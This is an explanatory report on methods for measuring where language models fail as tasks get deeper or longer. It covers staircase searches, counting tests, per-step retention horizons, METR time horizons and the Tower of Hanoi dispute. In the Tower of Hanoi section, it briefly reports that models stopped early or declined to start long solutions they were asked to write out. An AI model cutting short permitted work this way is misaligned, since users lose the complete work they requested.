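In the *method of constants*, the experimenter chooses the levels in advance, runs a set of trials at each in random order, and fits a curve to the results. This full sweep can reveal a curve with an unexpected shape, but many of the trials are far from the threshold. According to laboratory notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the range has to be wide because the chosen levels must bracket the threshold, and trials with clearly audible or inaudible sounds do little to sharpen the estimate. ProLong's sweep similarly used many of its problems to test shallow depths.

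In the *method of limits*, the experimenter lowers the volume in equal steps until the listener misses a tone, then averages the last two levels. Levitt warns that this estimate can be substantially biased, by an amount that depends on the starting level and step size. A depth search that stops at the first failure works in much the same way. As the calculation for the 95% model shows, each depth tested on the way up is another chance to fail by accident, so smaller steps tend to lower the measured limit for the same model.

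A *staircase* avoids this by continuing after a failure. In the simplest version, the next problem is one level deeper after a correct answer and one level shallower after a wrong one, so the depth moves up and down around the threshold. Suppose a run goes through depths 8, 9, 10, 9, 8, 9, 10, 11, 10, 9 and 10. It turns around at 10, 8, 11 and 9, and the average of these turning points, 9.5, is the estimate. Levitt recommends continuing for at least six or eight turns and, if the experimenter has little idea where the threshold is, starting with large steps that shrink as the test goes on.

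This simple staircase settles at the depth where the model succeeds 50% of the time. To target a higher success rate, the experimenter can require several correct answers in a row before going deeper, while still going shallower after any error. If the rule requires k correct answers in a row and the model's success rate is p, the staircase settles where p^k = 0.5. That gives 70.7% for two in a row, 79.4% for three and 84.1% for four. A target of 95% would need about 14 in a row, so the depth would increase very slowly.

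The simple staircase, which raises the depth after a correct answer and lowers it after a wrong one, doesn't work on yes-or-no problems. A model that is guessing is right half the time, so the depth drifts without settling. If the rule requires two correct answers in a row before raising the depth, a guessing model meets it only one time in four, and the staircase returns to shallower problems.

A listener's hearing can drift during a session, and a listener who works out the rule can adjust their answers to it. These difficulties mostly disappear with a language model that receives each problem in a separate call, because it has no memory of the earlier ones. The one assumption Levitt calls essential still applies, that success must fall steadily as the level gets harder, at least in the region being tested.

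Staircase data may be accurate near the target level but a poor reflection of performance far from it, as Leek, Hanna and Marshall (1992) point out in *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures*. An evaluator who needs both the threshold and the everyday success rate can use doubling to find the rough region of the threshold, then a staircase or a dense set of tests within that region to locate it more precisely. A separate fixed set of problems, at the depths users will meet, can measure everyday success.

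### Counting until the model loses track

Another procedure lengthens a very simple task until the model fails. In May 2026 Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, introduced Stable Counting Capacity, a test in which the prompt contains a row of identical items ("a, a, a, ...") and the model must say how many there are. The models may not use tools. The test raises length rather than nesting, but the search would work the same way for depth:

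1. Start with a central length of 32 items.
2. Give the model 16 rows whose lengths are drawn at random from within 20% of the central length.
3. Work out the average size of the model's errors. If it is below 5% of the central length, the model passes and moves on to longer rows.
4. After a failure, keep halving the gap between the longest length passed and the shortest length failed.

The row lengths are random to prevent a model from succeeding by guessing. A model that has lost count may still produce a rough estimate of the row's length. In the supplement to *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, Dai and Fan calculate that the best fixed guess would be off by about 10% on average. It would be within 5% on a single row 24.6% of the time, but its average error over 16 rows would stay below 5% only about 0.025% of the time.

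Because the pass mark applies to the *average* error, a model can pass when all 16 answers are slightly wrong, and it can fail because of one large error. At a central length of 352, one answer that is off by 282 or more fails the model even if the other 15 are exact.

Dai and Fan tested 126 model variants this way. Claude Opus 4 reached 2,176 items and GPT-5.4 reached 608. About 30 variants failed at the starting length, and the search recorded them only as "less than 32" because it could not try shorter lengths. This limit was a bigger problem in a harder version, in which models counted records whose key matched the innermost item in a set of nested brackets. GPT-5.4 reached 416 matches, but the other seven OpenAI models tested all failed at 32, so the test does not show which of them came closest to passing.

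Dai and Fan replaced this search in their revised paper, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026). They give the model one row of every length, starting from a single item, and accept only the exact count. They do not treat the first wrong answer as the limit, because in 284 of 296 measurements the model answered correctly at some greater length. The first error also depends on how densely one tests, because each extra test is another chance to catch an isolated mistake.

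Instead they look for the cut that best divides the whole record into a mostly right part and a mostly wrong part. Suppose a model gets c₁ of the first k rows right and c₂ of the remaining m. With p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/m, the logarithm of the probability of that record is

c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (m − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

The method tries every cut and keeps the one that makes this largest, provided p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. Without that condition, the method could report a small dip from 100% to 95% as the model's limit.

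Suppose a record has 60 rows, and the model got 38 of the first 40 right and 2 of the last 20. The formula gives −14.4 with separate rates of 95% and 10%, and −38.2 with a single rate of 67%. The improvement of 23.8 is far more than the ln 60 = 4.1 needed to declare a limit, so the model's counting capacity would be 40. Testing continues until the method has found such a cut and the Wilson interval for the rows beyond it lies entirely below 50%. Unlike a fixed pass mark, this stopping rule accounts for uncertainty.

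Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. In repeated scans of ten models, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over a range about a tenth of the model's capacity. When accuracy falls this abruptly, it makes sense to take large steps to find the drop, then test densely around it.

The two versions of the test disagree about many models:

| Model | May version | Revised version |
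|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580 to 627 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 174 to 208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 352 | 518 |

The ranges cover runs with reasoning off and on. A stricter standard would explain the lower figures for Claude and GPT-5.4, but not Gemini's rise past GPT-5.4. Gemini may have risen because a few wildly wrong answers could make a model fail in the May version but count as ordinary errors in the revision. The output budget also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Limits found by different searches are not comparable, even when the task is identical.

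Some of the failures in the May table may have been service errors rather than counting errors. The table listed Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B among the models that failed at 32. The revision left both out because the company serving them returned an error whenever the instructions required a bare number. Test software can easily record this kind of error as an empty answer. Both models answered counting questions normally once Dai and Fan changed the instructions.

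Repeating a search shows how reliable a single result is. Dai and Fan rescanned nine models around their limits, five times each, and each model's results had a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% of its capacity. Scans that started from short rows varied more, and a single scan could differ from the others by 20% to 30%. Dai and Fan therefore do not interpret differences of that size between two models.

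Test conditions can change the result by much more than that. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Switching on reasoning made no difference to the median capacity in 77 matched comparisons, although the models typically wrote 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes help little here because the items are identical, so the model can't tell which item a note refers to. On tasks where the models could write down each intermediate value and find it again, three of them kept going at up to several times their counting capacity.

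## Stating where the failure threshold lies

When a search ends, the evaluator has a list of scores and must turn it into a statement about where the model fails. The choice of statement can change the answer by a factor of ten. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet track seven variables through between 5 and 50 updates, with 40 problems at each of ten lengths. It scored 97.5% at 5 steps, 90% at 10, 67.5% at 20 and 55% at 50. All of these are fair reports of that result:

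| Form of report | Result |
|---|---|
| First tested depth below 95% | 10 steps |
| First tested depth below 80% | 20 steps |
| Depth at 50% success | Not reached at 50 steps, or about 53 on a fitted curve |
| Per-step retention | 0.987 |
| Whole curve | Ten scores, with 95% intervals of about 6 to 16 points either side |

The failure threshold can be stated as the first depth where the score falls below a pass mark. This is easy to understand, but it depends on only one or two scores and on which depths the evaluator tested. Claude failed at 20 steps, but its score was back at 80% at 25, so the failure may be due to chance in a sample of 40 problems. The threshold can also be stated as the depth where a fitted curve crosses 50%. This uses every score, but most people want a tool that succeeds more than half the time.

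Per-step retention is the probability that a model carries out the next step correctly, given that every earlier step was correct. If it is constant along the chain, an evaluator can use it to calculate the threshold for any success level. Reporting the full curve of success rate against depth takes the most space but requires the fewest assumptions. Readers can calculate the other figures from the curve, but they can't reconstruct it from any of them.

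### From one step to a whole task

Suppose a task has N steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right with probability p. Its chance of completing two steps is p × p, and its chance of completing all N is

success = p^N

The horizon H is the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H ln(p) = ln(s), so

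H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula by assuming that each step succeeds independently with the same probability and that the model never corrects a mistake.

For p = 0.987, ln(p) is −0.0131. The 50% horizon is −0.693 / −0.0131, or about 53 steps, and the 95% horizon is −0.0513 / −0.0131, or about 4 steps. There is no 99% horizon, because a single step fails 1.3% of the time. Under this formula, the 50% horizon is about 13.5 times the 95% horizon for any value of p.

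Retention quoted on its own can obscure how quickly failures compound over many steps. Chapra and colleagues advise against relying on a model with a retention below 0.93 for tasks of more than about 20 steps. But 0.93^20 is 0.23, so a model with a retention of exactly 0.93 would fail about three in four 20-step tasks. Its 50% horizon is between 9 and 10 steps.

When p is close to 1, a small change in p has a large effect on the 50% horizon. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues argue that progress can therefore appear to slow on short tests while the length of the tasks a model can finish is still growing fast. This sensitivity also magnifies measurement error. The 95% interval for Claude's retention is narrow, from 0.985 to 0.989, but the corresponding 50% horizon ranges from 46 to 63 steps.

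### When a model's own errors cause more errors

The formula holds only if retention stays constant, and Sinha and colleagues tested whether it does. They gave models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

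All the models except the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, they would have had a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was right, the models still did worse than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text lowers accuracy. The more wrong answers the team inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning and attribute it to a language model's tendency to continue the patterns in its text, including patterns of mistakes.

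Increasing model size fixed only one of these problems. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but they too got worse as more of those answers were wrong. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models that didn't reason, deleting the earlier turns also helped, but asking them to check their work did not fully fix the problem.

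Self-conditioning affects the measurement of p more than it affects the formula. The chance of an error-free run is the product of the success rates at each step, given no earlier mistakes, so what happens after the first mistake doesn't affect it. Qwen3-32B's early decline must therefore come from steps it got wrong before it had made any other mistake. An evaluator who averages accuracy over whole conversations, including the turns after a mistake, will underestimate both p and how long the model can work without error. Self-conditioning lowers performance in tasks where a mistake is not fatal, because it makes recovery less likely.

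### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

Chapra and colleagues applied the p^N model to three families of problems, each with 5 to 50 steps in increments of five:

- In the grid family, the model rotates a 3 × 3 grid of numbers, shifts its rows and swaps its corners.
- In the variable family, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits.
- In the alliance family, ten agents form alliances and rivalries one at a time, and the model must work out everything each new tie implies for the others before answering a question about one pair.

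Depth and length are equal, as in the plain chains of the Logic Chain test. Five models attempted 40 problems at each length in each family, for a total of 6,000 trials. The models were old when the paper appeared in June 2026, since GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. The team also had no access to dedicated reasoning models. The results are useful mainly as a worked example of the method.

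For each model and family, Chapra and colleagues chose the value of p that made the observed scores most probable:

| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 | 0.987 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek | 0.924 | 0.955 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 | 0.767 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.688 | 0.634 | 0.500 |

The two values of 0.500 are the lowest the fitting procedure allowed, so they don't mean that the models got half the steps right. Llama solved none of its 400 alliance problems, and GPT-4o mini solved one.

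Chapra and colleagues write that the curve fits in all three families and explains more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on the first two. One can check this by calculating p^N and comparing it with the scores they published. Each cell below gives the observed score, then the fitted one:

| Steps | Claude, variables | DeepSeek, variables | Claude, alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5% / 94% | 37.5% / 79% | 35% / 48% |
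| 10 | 90% / 88% | 30% / 63% | 5% / 23% |
| 15 | 85% / 82% | 45% / 50% | 0% / 11% |
| 20 | 67.5% / 77% | 52.5% / 40% | 0% / 5% |
| 25 | 80% / 72% | 30% / 32% | 5% / 3% |
| 30 | 57.5% / 68% | 35% / 25% | 7.5% / 1% |
| 35 | 70% / 63% | 30% / 20% | 2.5% / 1% |
| 40 | 57.5% / 59% | 17.5% / 16% | 2.5% / 0% |
| 45 | 52.5% / 55% | 22.5% / 13% | 0% / 0% |
| 50 | 55% / 52% | 12.5% / 10% | 5% / 0% |

The curve fits Claude's scores on the variables problems well, but not DeepSeek's. A model with a true success rate of 79% would score as low as 37.5% on 40 problems less than once in a million tries, and a flat line at DeepSeek's average of 31% would fit its ten scores better than the curve does. A steady loss of accuracy at each step therefore doesn't explain DeepSeek's failures on the short problems.

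Two models can also have nearly the same retention but perform differently. On the grid problems, Gemini's retention was 0.930 and Claude's was 0.929, yet Gemini solved 55% of the 10-step problems and Claude solved 25%. At 45 steps, Gemini solved 2.5% and Claude solved 15%. The retention figures would therefore not help someone choose between them for ten-step tasks.

The estimate p^N was too low for Claude on the longest grid problems, where it predicted about 4% success at 45 steps. Chapra and colleagues regard p^N as optimistic because one error makes later ones more likely, but later errors can't fail a problem that has already failed. A mixture of easy and hard problems could explain Claude's higher success rate, because the easy ones would still be solved at lengths well beyond the point where average accuracy drops sharply.

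The models had to write down the state after each step, which also lets us test the assumption that no model recovers from a mistake. Of all correct final answers, 14.5% followed at least one wrong step. For Claude, the share was 8% on variables and 56% on alliances, where it had only 25 correct answers. Chapra and colleagues call these answers lucky guesses, and when they examined 20 of them from the alliance family, they found no valid alternative route to the answer. In some cases, the model may instead have made a mistake and later corrected it. Either way, a threshold based on final answers will be deeper than one that also requires correct steps.

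Observed accuracy on the alliance problems never crosses 50%, because the shortest problems had five steps and the best score on them was already 35%. The paper nevertheless describes Claude's 50% horizon of 4.7 steps, calculated from its retention of 0.863, as matching the depth where that crossing occurs. Calculating retention from the 35% score alone would give 0.81 and a horizon of 3.3 steps. The data establish only that every model's threshold lay at or below the lowest depth tested. The team would have needed problems of one to four steps to locate the thresholds.

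### Thresholds outside the tested range

Statisticians call a value censored when it is known only to lie on one side of a limit. Censored data are common in medical research. If a trial ends after five years and a patient is still alive, the researchers know only that the patient survived for more than five years. When more than half the patients are alive at the end, researchers report the median survival as "not reached". In a depth search, "not reached" likewise means that the threshold lies somewhere beyond the greatest depth tested.

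A threshold can also be censored from below when a model fails at the lowest depth tested, as with the alliance problems. It is censored on both sides when a search stops with untested depths between the last pass and the first failure.

Entries like these can make an average misleading. Suppose three models have thresholds of 12, 20 and "not reached at 40". Recording the last one as 40 gives an average of 24, which is too low by an unknown amount. Leaving it out gives 16, which is worse because it removes the best model. The median is 20 however far the third model could have gone. When fitting a statistical model to many such results, the analyst represents a "not reached at 40" entry by the probability that the threshold exceeds 40, rather than the probability of an exact value.

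If a model solves 20 out of 20 problems at 128 steps, its failure threshold can be reported as "not reached at 128 steps, 20 of 20 correct" without assuming anything about untested depths. The horizon formula can also give a numerical estimate. The model's true success rate at 128 steps is at least 86% with 95% confidence, which the formula converts to a 50% horizon of at least 592 steps. But that figure assumes that retention stays constant for hundreds of steps that nobody tested.

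A result of "not reached" can be due to chance. Claude never scored below 50% on the variable problems, but its score at 50 steps was only 22 out of 40 (55%). The interval around that score runs from about 39% to 71%, so Claude's true 50% threshold could lie slightly inside the tested range.

### METR's task-length horizons

The best-known horizons measure tasks by how long they take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task duration at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, since models usually finish much faster than people.

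METR does not assume a constant loss per step. It fits a logistic curve, which in the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amounts to

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The horizon for any other success level p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). With two adjustable numbers, the distance between the 50% and 80% horizons can vary from model to model. For Claude Opus 4.6 they were about 12 hours and a little over one hour. Under p^N, a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have meant almost four hours at 80%.

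The gap is wide partly because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, and much less how often it would succeed at any one of them.

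A fitted horizon can also be inconsistent with the scores near it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes, although it solved around 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. It solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the fitted curve.

The difficulties grow when a model can solve nearly all the available tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI explained in April 2026 that METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves to estimate a curve precisely. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, though METR's set contained no task longer than 30 hours.

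With so little data on the longest tasks, much of the result depends on which curve is fitted. In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the record strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the logistic curve, and without them it dropped more steeply. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

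METR has responded by reporting limits and adding longer tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, although only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was effectively a censored threshold: "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*.

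METR published the next set of tasks on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

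Some evaluators fill the gap with assumptions instead. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applies a similar method to Astra when it must answer without written reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the short-answer tests gave a median horizon of 7.2 hours, with an interval that started at 13 minutes and had no upper bound. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the single best-fitting estimate of the horizon from 150 minutes to about 19. A commenter objected that nothing in the data implied zero success on such tasks, and preferred to say only that the horizon was probably above eight minutes. One of the real tests measured depth directly by having Astra follow a chain of lookups. It made no mistakes up to ten links, the longest chain tested, so its entry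 for that test is "not reached at 10".

Depth has two advantages over human time as a scale. A generator can always produce a deeper problem, so an evaluator who reports "not reached" has run out of budget rather than tasks. Depth is also exact, while human time is an estimate. For example, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%.

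Equal increases on either scale are not necessarily equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Going from depth 5 to 10 may likewise differ in difficulty from going from 10 to 20, and the whole curve is needed to compare them.

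### What to include in a threshold statement

Others can check a threshold, or compare it with another, only if the statement gives these items:

- The task, with the definition of depth, the depths tested and the chance level.
- The success level, such as 50% or 80%.
- The number of problems at each depth and the interval around each score, or around the threshold if it comes from a fitted curve.
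- The output budget, and whether running out of it counted as a failure. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens before it publishes a result.
- The tools and the software around the model. An evaluator who lets a model run code on a nested expression is testing something else.
- The prompt, including whether the model could reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn when it had to answer directly, whereas DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, could add over 100. Layout can matter too. On alliance problems of 15 steps, Chapra and colleagues raised Claude's score from 0 to 4 out of 20 by labelling each agent's position.
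- The exact model version and the date. "DeepSeek-chat", the name that Chapra and colleagues give for one of their models, has no version number, which makes the result hard to repeat.

A complete statement for an imaginary model could be short: "In tests on 3 March, version 2.1 of the model fell below 80% accuracy between depths 12 and 14 on chains of two-input Boolean operators. The answers were balanced, and the chance level was 50%. The model got 88 of 100 problems right at depth 12 (95% interval 80% to 93%) and 60 of 100 at depth 14 (50% to 69%). It could write out its steps and had 8,000 output tokens per problem, but no tools. We counted unfinished answers as wrong. The prompt and the scores at all other depths are attached."

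## Whether the Tower of Hanoi results showed a limit of the models or of the test

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks but failed almost completely at around eight or nine. This is the most disputed failure threshold for language models. Some readers saw a basic flaw in the models, while others blamed the test. Both were partly right, and the dispute illustrates most of the mistakes that can produce a false threshold.

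### The puzzle and its solution

The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg. *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) explains that the only allowed move is to take the top disk from one peg and put it on another peg, but never on a smaller disk.

The solution is recursive. To get the largest disk to the third peg, the player must first move everything else out of the way:

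1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from the middle peg to the third.

The first and last steps are each the same puzzle with one disk fewer, and a single disk takes one move. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Starting from M(1) = 1, the totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, so M(n) = 2^n − 1. With three disks, the small disk goes to the third peg, the medium disk goes to the middle peg, and the small disk goes on top of the medium one. The large disk then goes to the third peg, the small disk to the first, the medium disk to the third, and the small disk on top of the medium one, for a total of seven moves.

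Each extra disk adds one level of recursion but roughly doubles the length of the solution. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575, so a model that fails on a bigger tower may be failing because of the solution's length.

### What the Apple researchers found

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could change:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, with more disks for a harder puzzle.
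- **Checker Jumping**, in which n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing**, in which n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World**, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

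"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from it, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. It also compared Claude and DeepSeek with versions that did not reason first. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and no tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models had an output budget of 64,000 tokens. A simulator played through every answer, accepting solutions longer than the shortest one but rejecting any answer with an illegal move.

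On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both scored zero. The reasoning models began to fail on the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks, which require 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. The models failed on puzzles with much shorter solutions in Checker Jumping, with four checkers a side (24 moves), and River Crossing, with three pairs (11 moves).

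Two further findings made the collapse look like more than ordinary difficulty. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then began to write less near the point of collapse, even though most were far below their output budget. The drop was clearest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues also put the recursive algorithm into the prompt, expecting that following it would take much less work than finding it. The models still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

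Critics suggested that the models already knew this famous algorithm, so supplying it added nothing. Shojaee and colleagues answered that supplying an algorithm for the less familiar Checker Jumping had not helped either. This is weak support, because the Checker Jumping pseudocode is a procedure for trying every possible move and backing out of dead ends, so the model still has to do all the searching.

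*Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (Willison, 2025) recounts how Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of language models, collected seven rebuttals to the Apple paper and answered each. Willison's own impression was that the models run out of output tokens because the puzzles get so long.

### Output limits, automatic scoring and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, relied mainly on the same explanation. If each move takes about ten tokens, a full solution for n disks takes about 10 × (2^n − 1). A budget of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (about 82,000). Every model must therefore fail at 13 disks, however well it reasons, and an evaluator who records a reasoning failure there has measured only the output budget.

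This can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen's original version put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models write out the complete list of moves again at every step. Readers pointed out that they don't. In version 2, Lawsen corrected the estimate, changed the abstract's claim that the tests "systematically exceed" output limits to "risk exceeding" them, and acknowledged that most of the models collapsed well before the limit.

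Lawsen then argued that the models were stopping early rather than failing. In one attempt to repeat the test, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. An automatic scorer gives this answer zero, the same as an illegal move. *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* quotes a similar observation by Sean Goedecke, who found that models often judged hundreds of steps to be too many and never started. If so, going from eight disks to ten would change the test from whether a model can carry out the algorithm to whether it can find a way to avoid carrying it out. Early stopping would also explain why the models wrote less near the collapse. *Lost in Context* (2026) has since used Tower of Hanoi prompts to study such behaviour, which it calls "context anxiety".

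Early stopping can't account for all the failures either. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report where the first wrong move came. With eight disks it was typically around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks it was within about the first 100 of 1,023. An illegal move at that point is a mistake, whatever the model might have done later.

Lawsen's strongest point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. A boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across under the rules, but Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. Running a solver on the puzzles beforehand would have exposed the error. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and also drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Neither change affects the thresholds. The models had mostly collapsed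 by three pairs, which can be solved, so the impossible puzzles only lengthened the part of the curve that was already flat.

Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions had to do more work than it needed to pass. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

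Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of asking them to list all 32,767 moves. They almost always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. This is good evidence that the models could state the recursive procedure, but weaker evidence that they could derive it themselves, because, as Shojaee and colleagues note, standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. Writing the program also doesn't test whether a model can carry out the procedure.

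### Repeating the test without the faults

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks, often repeating the same legal moves in a loop.

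The River Crossing results were very different. When given only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini also had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size with which the models Apple tested had collapsed at three pairs. That collapse was specific to those models and was not caused by the impossible puzzles.

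In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) checked whether the output budget explained the failures. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models on up to eight disks with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached that limit, but the models' accuracy still collapsed. The researchers then gave Claude and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moved one disk, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, so the models no longer had to keep track of the disks. With the tool, the models failed at even fewer disks, often because they kept returning to earlier positions. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact points of failure are uncertain.

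These experiments rule out the output budget as the cause of the collapse at eight disks, but they don't identify what caused it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the puzzle was too complex for the model. Occasional mistakes could also explain their result. Splitting the solution into short requests still leaves 255 moves, each of which could be wrong, and their procedure didn't correct mistakes.

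### How a steady error rate can look like a cliff

Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, regardless of the number of disks. Under the p^N formula, it solves 88% of seven-disk puzzles (0.999^127), 36% of ten-disk puzzles (0.999^1,023) and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles (0.999^4,095). Plotted against the number of disks, its success rate falls steeply even though its accuracy per move stays the same, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

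By this formula, DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate on eight-disk puzzles implies a success rate of about 99.3% per move, which predicts that it would solve 43% of seven-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk puzzles. A model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time, so a score of zero at nine disks is not evidence of a new kind of failure.

A model with a 1% chance of error on each move makes its first mistake at move 100 on average, whether the solution has 1,000 moves or 4,000. So the early errors that Shojaee and colleagues emphasise, about 10% of the way through a ten-disk solution, don't show a breakdown either.

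Some of the observations count against a constant error rate. Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. A constant error rate would not make the first mistake come earlier in a bigger puzzle or make a model write less reasoning.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) always used ten disks but asked for only the first c moves, so they could vary the number of moves without changing the puzzle. They shuffled the disks' labels to make memorised solutions useless, and they gave the models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move: write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. Its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

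Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as c increased, with the same kind of collapse that Shojaee and colleagues had seen. The models didn't have to discover a strategy, and the number of disks never changed. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse came from an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

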